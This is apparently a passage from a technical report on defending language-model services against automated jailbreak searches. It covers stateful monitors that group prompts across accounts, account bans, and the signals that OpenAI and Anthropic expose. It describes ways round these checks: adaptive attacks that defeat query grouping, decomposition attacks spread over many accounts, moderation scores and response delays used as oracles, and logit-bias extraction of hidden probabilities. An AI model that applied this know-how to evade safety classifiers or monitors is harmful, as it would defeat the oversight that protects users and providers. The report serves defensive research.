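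Keeping a separate record for each account doesn't help much if the attacker has many accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each image with recent images from all users and refuses any that are too similar to an earlier one, instead of closing the account. It detected most attacks within two to six queries and reduced their success rate to 0%. Attackers who kept going after detection had succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against Chen and colleagues' defence.

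In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) then defeated Blacklight and three other stateful defences with attacks that used information from the refusals. On every dataset, at least one version of their attack succeeded 99% of the time or more, and the extra queries cost $1 to $18.

Ordinary attacks beat Chen and colleagues' defence using 2 to 21 accounts. HopSkipJump, for example, needed 1,063 queries and 21 accounts, or about 50 queries per account. The detector worked as well as before, but attacks now needed so few queries that losing accounts no longer mattered much.

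Defences newer than *Blacklight* may work better on images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that Feng and colleagues' attack beats a newer defence only by adding so much noise that the altered image is no longer useful. Jailbreak attackers don't have this limit, because their prompts can look as strange as they like.

### Grouping prompts across accounts

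Similar prompts are weaker evidence of an attack than similar images. Thousands of students may ask about the same homework problem, and an attacker can make the same forbidden request in very different words. A stateful defence for text therefore has to compare prompts by meaning and then judge whether a group of similar prompts is harmful.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this while the service is running:

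1. An ordinary safety monitor reads each new request and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar requests get similar lists.
3. The system compares this list with the average of each existing group. The groups contain requests from all accounts. The new request joins the closest group or, if none is close enough, starts a new one.
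4. A second monitor reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones in related groups and decides whether to refuse it. This happens only if the request is suspicious but not suspicious enough to refuse outright, or if several moderately suspicious requests have built up in the group.

Comparing a request with group averages is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request. For about 99% of requests, the system adds almost no delay.

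The researchers designed the monitor to catch attackers who split a cyberattack into harmless-looking jobs and spread them over many accounts. To test it, they had gpt-oss-120b, an open model that could not solve any of the test tasks alone, give small jobs to the stronger GPT-5.2. Together, the models solved 37% to 40% of the tasks. The next table compares the new monitor with an ordinary one that reads each conversation separately.

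| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Groups | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Groups | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Grouping helped in both settings, but each monitor caught fewer attacks when there was more harmless traffic. Real services probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each attack, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of grouping narrows as harmless traffic grows.

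Six people also attacked the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They could see its suspicion scores and groups, which a real attacker could not. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same prompt under different IDs. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions.

### Stopping automated jailbreak searches

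Sabolić and colleagues adapted this design to defend against iterative searches. The second model first reads a group once it contains five different queries. If the model classifies the group as harmful, the service blocks every later query that joins that group, whereas Brown and colleagues' monitor decides only about the current request. The table shows success rates on the same 35 requests as in the one-bit experiments.

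| Attack | Stateless defence | Stateful defence |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking (BPJ) | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR with one-bit feedback | 80% | 9% |
| First attempts only, no learning | 60% | 11% |

PAIR succeeded on three requests and the attack that does not learn from feedback succeeded on four, although PAIR had twice the query budget. Feedback had stopped helping because once the service blocks a group of queries, it gives the same reply to all of them, and the attacker learns nothing from it. The defence therefore removes the attacker's last bit of information, but only for queries that resemble the attack.

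The 9% figure depends on how well the attack and the classifier are tuned. With better instructions, PAIR reached about 26%, or 49% with ten times as many queries. Better instructions for the classifier then cut the improved attack's success rate to 0% on 15 of the requests, without blocking more harmless queries.

The researchers designed attacks to stop the defence from grouping the queries or from recognising the group as harmful. These attacks succeeded on 97% to 100% of the requests.

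The stateful defence worked very well until someone deliberately attacked it, as had happened with similar defences for image classifiers. A real provider might do better than this test suggests, because the researchers used general-purpose models instead of classifiers trained for the task, and their defence ignored all account information.

### Harmless queries blocked by mistake

With grouping, the service blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, up from 0.35%. Sabolić and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because they removed borderline prompts from the test traffic.

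These mistakes also affect some users more than others. If the service wrongly blocks a group of queries, everyone who asks a similar question gets a refusal. An attacker can exploit this to disrupt the service. In one test, 250 hostile queries, or 0.1% of all traffic, added 5.2 percentage points to the share of harmless queries blocked.

If an operator requires queries to be more alike before grouping them, fewer unrelated queries are grouped by mistake, but an attack's queries split into more groups and the attack becomes harder to catch. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off mathematically and derives upper limits on how many attacks such defences can detect.

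### Closing accounts

A simpler stateful defence counts the blocked queries from each account and closes the account when there are too many. BPJ used 660,000 queries against Constitutional Classifiers, from accounts that were exempt from bans. To estimate what bans would have cost the attacker, suppose that

- the classifier flags half of the queries,
- the service closes an account after ten flags, and
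- the attacker replaces every closed account.

The search then produces 330,000 flags and uses up 33,000 accounts, each lasting about 20 queries. If each account costs $1, the attacker spends $33,000 on accounts, a hundred times as much as on queries.

The next table applies the same ten-flag rule to other searches. In the second row, the attacker keeps flagged queries down to 1% of the total and so needs about 12 times as many queries, as calculated earlier.

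| Search | Queries | Share flagged | Accounts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPJ | 660,000 | 50% | 33,000 |
| BPJ, avoiding flags | 8.2 million | 1% | 8,200 |
| PAIR with one-bit feedback, full budget | 9,600 | 50% | 480 |
| PAIR reading the replies, full budget | 90 | 50% | 5 |

Avoiding flags saves three quarters of the accounts but makes the search much longer. Bans do little against PAIR when it can read the replies, because it finishes before losing many accounts. They seriously obstruct an attacker only when the attack needs thousands of queries, so hiding signals and bans work better together than separately. Neither helps much against prompts prepared on a surrogate. McKenzie and colleagues' surrogate attack sent 40 queries per request, which would use up only four accounts even if the classifier flagged every query.

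A well-funded attacker might be able to obtain 33,000 accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a case Anthropic reported in 2026, in which someone used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities.

The ten-flag rule would also catch honest customers. If a classifier blocks 0.35% of harmless queries, a customer reaches ten flags after about 2,900 queries on average. At the 3.5% rate of Sabolić and colleagues' stateful defence, it takes about 290. To avoid this, an operator would have to let old flags expire or judge each account by the share of its queries that the classifier flags. An attacker could lower that share by adding harmless queries, but would have to pay for them.

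### Accounts that the service can't connect

Identity checks make each new account more expensive. Chen and colleagues assumed that an account might require a credit card or a phone number. If a stricter check raised the price of an account from $1 to $20, the 33,000 accounts in the estimate would cost $660,000. Such checks also exclude honest people who lack the right documents or don't want to reveal who they are.

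Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, tested defences against an attacker with accounts that the service can't connect. They used 91 harmful programming tasks, each of which the attacker could split into requests that honest users also make. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same functions and 0.5% of unrelated ones. None of the ten policies they tested, including a baseline with no defence, stopped the attacks within these limits. One policy, based on Brown and colleagues' monitor, blocked nothing at the setting chosen for the test.

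The researchers also calculated how well an ideal monitor could perform if it were given the exact purpose of each request. If honest users make comparable harmless requests from long-standing accounts, the monitor can treat new accounts as suspicious and stop every attack at the first attempt while blocking only 0.8% of those harmless requests. If honest users also use new accounts, the same protection requires blocking 17.5%.

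Retrying removes most of the defence's advantage. Even in the favourable case, attack success rises to 37% with two attempts per request and 92% with sixteen. Feedback also helps the attacker. A standard learning algorithm given only the service's decision to allow or block each request succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never changed approach.

These results are probably too pessimistic for jailbreak searches. An honest user may well need one piece of a split-up task, but is unlikely to send hundreds of variants of the same forbidden request. A defence can also link the queries in a jailbreak search by their content, even when it can't link the accounts, which is why Sabolić and colleagues' defence worked without account data. Links between accounts matter more when the attacker disguises that content.

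Khilar tested how well a monitor can use query text to find accounts that work together to copy a model. On new data, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks. But Khilar found no usable detector when the cooperating accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total. The 33,000 accounts in the estimate would fall below that share on any service with more than about 1.3 million accounts.

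The text of queries was much more useful when combined with other evidence. When Khilar assumed that the provider had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts, for example from payment details, comparing queries raised the total to between 96% and 100%. The test also assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, so a real investigation would probably find fewer accounts.

### Shared keys and privacy

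Many people use a language model through another company's product, which may send all of its users' queries through one API key. If the product sends a million harmless queries a day and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.35% of them, the key will get ten flags in about four minutes. Closing the key would cut off every user of the product, but exempting it would let attackers avoid being cut off by going through the product.

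Sun and colleagues point out that treating unrelated users as one can also make their harmless requests look like parts of an attack. The service could ask the company to attach a separate identifier to each user's queries, but it would then depend on the company to do this honestly and accurately.

Honest customers can resemble attackers even when they use several accounts. In Khilar's tests, harmless groups used 3 or 10 accounts to run a standard set of maths questions. They triggered the detector in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as real copying campaigns did.

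Stateful defences also have to store information about users' queries. Chen and colleagues warn that keeping queries longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, and their system stores a compressed representation of each image instead of the image itself. Li and colleagues keep only fingerprints that can't be turned back into images, and they suggest deleting them every day or two.

A second model that has to read text queries can't work from fingerprints alone, but it may be able to work from summaries. Sabolić and colleagues built another version of their defence in which the model that judged each group read only short summaries of the queries. This version still stopped ordinary BPJ on every request, although an adapted attack succeeded on 94%. The service must still process the original queries to write the summaries, but it wouldn't have to show a user's exact words to the model that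 judges the group.

A service could also limit how fast each person can send queries without recording who sent which. *STAR* (2026) describes a system that caps how often each registered user can log in during a given period and prevents the service from linking one login to another. If each login allowed one query and the cap were 100 a day, a search of 660,000 queries would take one user 18 years, but 1,000 registered users could finish it in a week. The service couldn't count flags for each user, so it would have to give up account bans, but it could still group queries by their content.

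## What deployed services reveal

OpenAI and Anthropic now withhold log-probabilities and full reasoning traces on several of their strongest models. But Anthropic tells customers which policy area a blocked request fell under, and OpenAI gives free harm scores for any text a customer submits.

The table shows what the two companies documented for developers in late 2026.

| Signal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
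|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Up to 20 tokens per position on some models, with reasoning turned off; none on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol; GPT-6.2 Astra not confirmed | None through the OpenAI-compatible interface; native API not confirmed |
| Reasoning text | Encrypted copy on request; readable summary not confirmed | Summary on request, never the full text |
| Block by a safety classifier | An error code or a generic notice | A reply with the stop code "refusal", a policy area and a short explanation |
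| Refusal by the model itself | Text in a separate "refusal" field | Ordinary text |
| Harm scores | 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories, on request | None in the documented refusals |
| Separate moderation service | Yes, free | Not confirmed |

The same details are unconfirmed for Google, Microsoft Azure and hosts of open-weight models. Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to Claude, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* covers both companies' platforms.

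The evidence on Google is older and mixed. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer received an error message that Gemini 2.0 Flash did not support log-probabilities. A reply in another thread, *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, confirmed that Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface didn't return them either. But Wang and colleagues attacked Gemini 2.5 using the five most likely tokens at each position. Availability therefore seems to have varied between models or interfaces.

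For open-weight models, it matters less what a hosting service returns, because an attacker can download the model and read every log-probability in private. The service can still protect any classifiers it has added.

### Log-probabilities on current models

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove any request for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. An attacker can therefore use log-probabilities to score prompts only on the first three models, and only while they aren't reasoning. A prompt that works then may fail when reasoning is turned on.

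An attacker could still develop a prompt on GPT-6.1 Terra with reasoning off and then try it on GPT-6 Astra, using one OpenAI model as a surrogate for another.

OpenAI gives no reason for the restriction. The same rule removes the settings for temperature and for limiting less probable words, so it may have more to do with how OpenAI runs reasoning models than with jailbreaks.

Anthropic has an interface that lets programs written for OpenAI's API use Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field empty in the response. It also ignores the token bonuses that once helped attackers recover hidden probabilities from OpenAI.

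Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any temperature below 1. Answers to the same prompt therefore vary randomly, and an attacker who compares two prompts by their answers may need several samples of each. But the restriction doesn't clearly make a search harder overall, since attacks in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment needed more queries at low temperatures.

### How probabilities exposed model details

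Log-probabilities can also reveal trade secrets. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used them to estimate the size of part of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a figure OpenAI had not disclosed.

In its last step, a language model turns a list of d numbers, which represents the text so far, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The number d, called the embedding size, is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. The model calculates the scores by multiplying the list h by a fixed table of numbers W:

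scores = W × h

Each output contains 100,000 scores, but only d of them can vary independently, where d is the embedding size. Suppose a tiny model has three tokens and an embedding size of 2, and the third token's score always equals the sum of the other two. Anyone with two sufficiently different outputs can work out this rule and predict the third score from the first two.

To find the embedding size, d, the researchers collected outputs until each new one was a linear combination of earlier ones. The number of independent outputs at that point equals d. The method also works with probabilities, after a mathematical conversion.

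"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" analyzed nearly 6,000 outputs collected from GPT-3.5 Turbo in February 2024. The number of linearly independent outputs levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. The paper's guess for the true embedding size was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs would push the count up. Most known models of that embedding size have about 7 billion parameters, but GPT-3.5 Turbo could have had many more if it used only some of them for each token.

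The API returned only a few probabilities at a time, so the researchers used the token bonus to reveal the rest. If a customer adds a bonus of β to one token's score, the original probability is

p = p′ × (q / q′) × e^(−β)

where p and p′ are the token's probabilities without and with the bonus, and q and q′ are those of the most likely token. For example, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.9. With a bonus of 10 on another token, the API reports 0.72 for the most likely token and 0.2 for the other. The other token's original probability was about 0.00001, far too low to appear in an ordinary list.

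Each call could reveal four new tokens, so one complete output took about 25,000 calls. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that learning the full pattern of a model's outputs this way would cost about $512. If the API hid log-probabilities but kept the bonus, an attacker could still find each probability by checking how large a bonus made the model choose that token. This slower method would cost an estimated $16,384, or 32 times as much.

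The second estimate is probably too low. It allows about eight calls per token, but repeatedly halving the range of possible bonuses to reach the stated precision would take about 27 calls. At that rate, hiding log-probabilities would make the attack roughly 100 times as expensive. Even so, if one attacker published the pattern, others could recover complete outputs with far fewer calls.

Carlini and colleagues developed a very similar attack at the same time. Finlayson and colleagues write that OpenAI apparently responded by relying on the remaining attacks being inefficient. This fits OpenAI's March 2024 change, which stopped the bonus from affecting the returned log-probabilities. The change was apparently meant to protect trade secrets, but it also hid a useful score from anyone searching for a jailbreak.

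Removing the bonus altogether would have been a stronger defence, since the researchers knew of no way to recover complete outputs without it. But they advised against removing either feature. They argued that knowing the embedding size would not let a competitor copy the model, and that customers could use the same methods to check whether a provider had changed its model.

### From full reasoning to an empty field

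Anthropic has twice reduced how much of its models' reasoning it shows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, the API leaves the reasoning field empty unless the customer asks for the summary.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, summaries keep the benefits of reasoning while preventing misuse. The empty field mainly lets the answer start to appear sooner. It offers little protection, because an attacker can get the summary back by changing one setting. Kuo and colleagues' results on o1 suggest that a summary may be enough to help an attack.

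The length of a hidden reasoning trace is harder to conceal than its text. Anthropic charges for every reasoning token, shown or not, and reports the total. An attacker can subtract the approximate length of the visible answer from that total to estimate the length of the reasoning, which is the signal *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* relies on. Anthropic could make this estimate less precise by charging for reasoning in blocks of, say, 1,000 tokens, but honest customers' bills would become less precise too.

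Both companies can also return an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which a customer's program sends back so the model can continue its work. OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists this as an option, while Anthropic includes it with each block of reasoning.

On four of Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, an encrypted trace works only for the account that created it or a linked account. If any other account sends the trace, the API drops it and continues without an error. Anthropic says the rule protects private information in shared transcripts and hinders people who copy a model's abilities by training on its outputs, because they can't move their collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

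### Which safeguard blocked the request

McKenzie and colleagues observed in 2025 that Claude Opus 4's API responses showed which component had blocked a query, and that an attacker could infer this for GPT-5. On both services, attackers can still tell a classifier's block from a model's refusal.

Anthropic documents three kinds of refusal. A refusal by a classifier has the stop code "refusal", a failed input check returns an HTTP error, and a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text.

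In June 2026, when its API passed a blocked request to a fallback model, Anthropic reported which model had declined and which had taken over. By November, it also reported which policy area had triggered the switch, and it had added a "general harms" category for blocks outside the four named areas.

Anthropic uses the policy category of a blocked request to choose which fallback model to recommend. If an edit changed the reported category from "cyber" to "general harms", an attacker would learn that the edit had affected the classifier's decision, even though the request was still blocked. A reply limited to "blocked" would hide that progress, and Anthropic could still use the category internally to choose the fallback model.

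OpenAI's notices to users have become less specific. In June 2026, OpenAI said that some models and app versions still showed an older message about "possible cybersecurity risk" or "possible biological safety risk". In the newer message, OpenAI told users only that the content couldn't be shown. OpenAI did not say why it changed the wording.

The API still identifies some blocks by subject. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a "cyber_policy" error code for suspicious activity on models that OpenAI rates as high-risk for cybersecurity. Most customers receive it after their activity passes a threshold and OpenAI suspends their access. Customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain can also receive it for a single request, sometimes partway through an answer. An attacker with such an account therefore gets a much more direct signal about each prompt.

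Delays can provide another signal. OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs extra checks on a user who might be breaking its rules. The answer starts to appear only if it passes. An attacker can therefore observe three outcomes: an immediate answer, a delayed answer and a block. If equally likely, these outcomes carry up to 1.58 bits of information, compared with 1 bit when the service can only allow or block an answer.

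A delayed answer could be especially useful to an attacker because it suggests that the prompt was nearly blocked. But the signal is unreliable, because OpenAI also considers the account's recent activity and ordinary answers can be slow for other reasons.

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* warns users that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed. The policy does depend on what the user is asking for, but classifiers make mistakes, and Sabolić and colleagues' attacks succeeded by finding wording that a classifier let through. The same page advises people with legitimate requests to narrow them and leave out unnecessary detail, so OpenAI also expects some rewritten requests to get a different result.

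### Moderation scores

OpenAI's moderation service is the clearest case of a company giving users numerical safety scores. The free service now scores text and images in 13 categories, including violence, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts.

Since 4 June 2026, customers have also been able to get these scores with a model's answer. Vaughan (2026), in *Inline Moderation Scores in the Responses API*, explains that developers previously had to make a second request, which took time and could let an AI agent start its next action before the scores arrived. The API now scores both the prompt and the answer. If the customer streams the answer, the scores arrive only after the model has finished writing.

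According to a reply in *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the scores are meant to help developers apply their own rules and decide whether to show an answer to a user. The scores don't block anything themselves.

An attacker can use scores to judge answers at no charge, as Kaneko and Baldwin did in their experiments. OpenAI warns that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, so the score is a crude measure and may rise only because the model is explaining its objection in more detail.

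The score for a prompt is more useful against companies that use this service to protect their own products. Suppose a company blocks every message that scores above 0.5 for violence but shows its users only "blocked" or "allowed". An attacker who knows which service the company uses can send the same message to OpenAI and read the score, so the company's limited replies hide little except its threshold.

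Hayase and colleagues searched an earlier version of the service in this way. McKenzie and colleagues address the same weakness by advising against offering a safeguard as a separate moderation service. OpenAI could look for such searches, since they pass through its servers. It plans to keep upgrading the model behind the scores. Upgrades may make old attacks fail, but they also force honest customers to adjust their thresholds.

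These scores probably reveal much less about the classifiers that protect OpenAI's models against biological and cyber misuse. OpenAI documents those checks separately, and the 13 categories don't include either subject by name.

### Charges for blocked requests

Developer documentation can't show how often attackers use any of these signals, but Anthropic's pricing changes suggest that it takes large-scale probing seriously.

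In June 2026, Anthropic did not charge for requests blocked before any output, whatever their category, or count them towards the customer's rate limit, the cap on how quickly an account can send requests. By November, it counted all blocked requests towards the limit and charged for those in three categories: biological harm, help with competing AI models, and attempts to extract reasoning.

Under the June rules, an attacker whose prompts were blocked by the biology classifier 99% of the time, before any output, paid for only the remaining 1%, whereas that attacker now pays for every prompt. But Boundary Point Jailbreaking cost only $330 for 660,000 queries, so the new charges alone would not stop a determined attacker.

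The change to the rate limit may matter more. If an account can send 100 requests a minute, 660,000 requests take about four and a half days. If half of them were blocked early and did not count toward the limit, the attacker could finish in just over two days. If 99% were blocked, the limit would allow the whole search in about an hour, although the service might not respond that quickly.

Anthropic still doesn't charge for cyber or general-harm requests that it blocks before any output. It charges for such blocks only in categories where it measures few mistaken ones, and it may change the list of categories as its classifiers improve. This policy protects honest customers, but as a result an attacker's search against the cyber classifier costs less than one against the biology classifier.

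### Warnings and bans

In its documentation of the GPT-5 safeguards, OpenAI says it sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests first receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

An attacker could finish most of the searches in the experiments within seven days. Davies and colleagues sent GPT-5's input classifier 800,000 queries, which would take a week at about 80 a minute. A PAIR search of 90 queries would take minutes. The warning would also give an attacker a reason to slow down or change accounts.

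OpenAI can act sooner than its documented timetable, however, because it reserves the right to restrict or block an account for suspicious activity. The timetable may describe how OpenAI treats a business with a few misbehaving users more accurately than how it treats an obvious automated attack.

OpenAI can suspend access to models with high cybersecurity risk while it reviews the activity. A customer who thinks the suspension is a mistake can ask for access before the seven-day period ends.

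OpenAI also partly addresses the problem of many people sharing one API key. Its *Safety best practices* asks companies to attach a "safety identifier" to each user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone who uses the product. The identifier is a scrambled version of a username or email address, so OpenAI doesn't see the original.

OpenAI may completely block one of these identifiers after a high-confidence violation, and it currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier. When OpenAI described its GPT-5 safeguards, these blocks applied to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. In cybersecurity cases, it describes temporarily suspending individual users after warnings and a human review.

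The identifiers are optional. A blocked user who opens a new account on the company's product gets a new identifier, so OpenAI asks companies to prevent this. Companies have a reason to cooperate, because the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

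## What honest users lose when signals are withheld

Most honest customers who request log-probabilities want to measure the model's confidence in its answer. A bank that uses a model to spot fraudulent payments, for example, can let software approve the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to staff. If the API stops returning log-probabilities, the bank can ask the same question many times or ask the model to state its confidence. These substitutes cost more but work just as well for some purposes.

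### Confidence in an answer

Suppose a model gives a 20% probability to the answer "fraud". With log-probabilities, the bank learns this from one call. Without them, it has to repeat the question and count how often the model answers "fraud". To estimate a probability p to within a margin m at 95% confidence, it needs

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

calls. For a probability of 20% and a margin of five percentage points, n is about 246. A margin of one point takes about 6,150 calls.

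Attackers also need 246 calls per estimate, but they need estimates only for the prompts they are comparing. Estimates for 1,000 candidate prompts take 246,000 calls, while estimates for a million payments take 246 million.

Few companies would pay for that, so rougher methods are the realistic alternative. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compares several on four text-sorting tasks with Qwen3-32B, an open model. In the table, error detection is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between the confidence and the share of correct answers. Cost is relative to asking for the answer alone.

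| Source of the confidence | Needs log-probabilities | Error detection | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | Yes | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0× |
| Agreement among four answers | No | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0× |
| Stated confidence | No | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7× |
| Stated confidence, average of four | No | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8× |
| Stated confidence in the two best guesses | No | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3× |
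| Stated confidence, weighted by the probability of each digit | Yes | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7× |

The answer's probability took the least computation but was not a good measure. Asking the model for its two best guesses, with a confidence for each, detected errors better and needed no log-probabilities. None of the methods was well calibrated, and only the two-guess method had a lower calibration error than random numbers, which had an error of 0.223.

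Another drawback of stated confidence is that models repeat a few numbers. When classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different values, and it stated 95% more than half the time. A company that wanted at least 98% accuracy on the reviews it left to the model would have had to set aside 39.7% of all the reviews for a person to read. Using log-probabilities to weight each digit by its probability reduced that share to 28.1%, even though the model's stated confidence was a reasonable guide on average.

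Agents are a harder case because one early mistake can spoil many later steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

### Tests and judges

Log-probabilities also let researchers repeat multiple-choice tests with fewer replies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities of the answer letters to simulate 100 runs of MMLU, a general knowledge test, and see how much a model's score varies by chance. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so 100 real runs would have taken about 1.4 million replies.

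Developers who use a model to grade text benefit in a similar way. Suppose the model gives one essay a 7 with 90% probability and an 8 with 10%, and gives another a 7 with 60% and an 8 with 40%. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.1 and 7.4. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. Without log-probabilities, a developer can approximate the average by sampling. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a method that averages eight scores. One API call can return all eight, but the model has to write eight replies instead of one.

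Attackers use judges too, but they can run an open model as the judge and read its log-probabilities privately. So hiding log-probabilities on a commercial model makes grading more expensive for honest customers without depriving attackers of a precise judge.

### Checking which model a service runs

A company that sells access to a model can save money by quietly replacing it with a cheaper version, such as one that stores its weights less precisely. Customers can rarely tell from the text. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the original versions of four models from less precise ones, but they were right only 48.7% to 51.7% of the time, about the same as guessing.

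Log-probabilities make such changes much easier to notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the letter "x" and compared the log-probabilities of the reply's first token over time. They tested this method, along with two that use only text, on 290 altered versions of five open models. The costs are for hourly checks over a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

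| Method | Detection score (0.5 is guessing) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Comparing samples of text | 0.670 | $146 |
| Repeating 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |

The team then watched 189 commercial endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Most were in open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. The researchers couldn't confirm the changes. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and two others did not reply.

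The cost advantage of log-probabilities has since shrunk. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses prompts to which a model has two equally likely first words. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so a customer who used to see both words now sees only one. The test needs only the output text, and it reached a detection score of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. That is about 16 times the cost of using log-probabilities, but the difference is too small for most customers to notice. The two tests used different sets of models, so the comparison is approximate.

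A bigger problem is that the substitute doesn't work everywhere. The researchers found suitable prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried. They couldn't test two others because those services hid the reasoning, including the first word. The method also works best at a temperature near zero, but recent Claude models reject that setting. A provider that hides several signals at once can therefore block the substitutes as well as the original.

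Even log-probabilities can't prove that a service is honest. A customer needs a genuine copy of a model to verify its identity, which rules out closed models. Cai and colleagues also warn that a dishonest provider could recognise an audit and answer it with the genuine model. They call log-probabilities the strongest software check available, but not accurate enough.

Complete sets of probabilities can show users what kind of change a provider made to a model. Finlayson and colleagues explain that if the outputs change but the linear pattern behind them stays the same, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A new pattern suggests full retraining. Users can also use the pattern to catch a company that sells an open model in breach of its licence.

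### What a clear refusal is worth

Suppose a pharmacy's software asks a model to summarise medicine leaflets. If a refusal arrives as ordinary text, the program may save "I can't help with that" as the summary. A separate refusal code lets the program send the leaflet to a pharmacist instead. An attacker gains very little from the code, because a judge can easily recognise most refusals from their text anyway.

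Naming the policy area behind each block helps a developer find the cause. If most of a week's blocks are labeled "biological harm" and come from a leaflet about the anthrax vaccine, the developer can reword the instructions, report the mistake or apply for special access. The developer can also dispute the label in an appeal. A developer who sees only "blocked" has to keep changing the prompt to see what gets through. Attackers do the same thing, and the repeated attempts add flags that could get the account closed.

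Attackers usually learn little from seeing which policy area a block falls under, since they know what they asked for. If 99% of an attacker's blocks carry the same label and the rest are spread over four others, the label adds only about 0.1 bits of information per block on average. The attacker learns more from the rare block whose label changes.

Models often give reasons for refusing that help neither side. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models respond to harmful requests, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none and only 6% cited a policy. A developer can check whether a provider has misapplied a policy, but can do little to dispute a general moral objection.

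Two experiments measured how users react. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate prewritten replies to requests with an innocent or a harmful motive. People rated full answers highest, whatever the motive. Next came vague, general answers with no mention that anything was being withheld, which had less than half the negative effect of a bare refusal. Bare refusals were rated lowest, and refusals with an explanation somewhat higher.

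That result is a problem for operators, because a vague answer gives an attacker's judge more to grade than a fixed refusal does, and an honest user may not realise that something is missing. The participants rated single replies while playing a role, so they never had to rely on the answers. Someone who needed the missing detail might have preferred a plain refusal.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied refusals in which the AI said it didn't know the answer. Each of the 599 participants rated 18 replies. When two were refusals, adding a short reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. People may react differently to safety refusals, but the result suggests that reducing mistaken blocks matters more to users than explaining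 them.

### Researchers and auditors

Professional testers of a model's safeguards need the same information as attackers, so limits on an attacker's search also limit theirs. If one prompt in a million gets through and the replies give no guidance, an honest tester who sends 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of finding one that works, and may report that the system is safe. Bans also obstruct testers, which is why Davies and colleagues needed accounts exempt from them.

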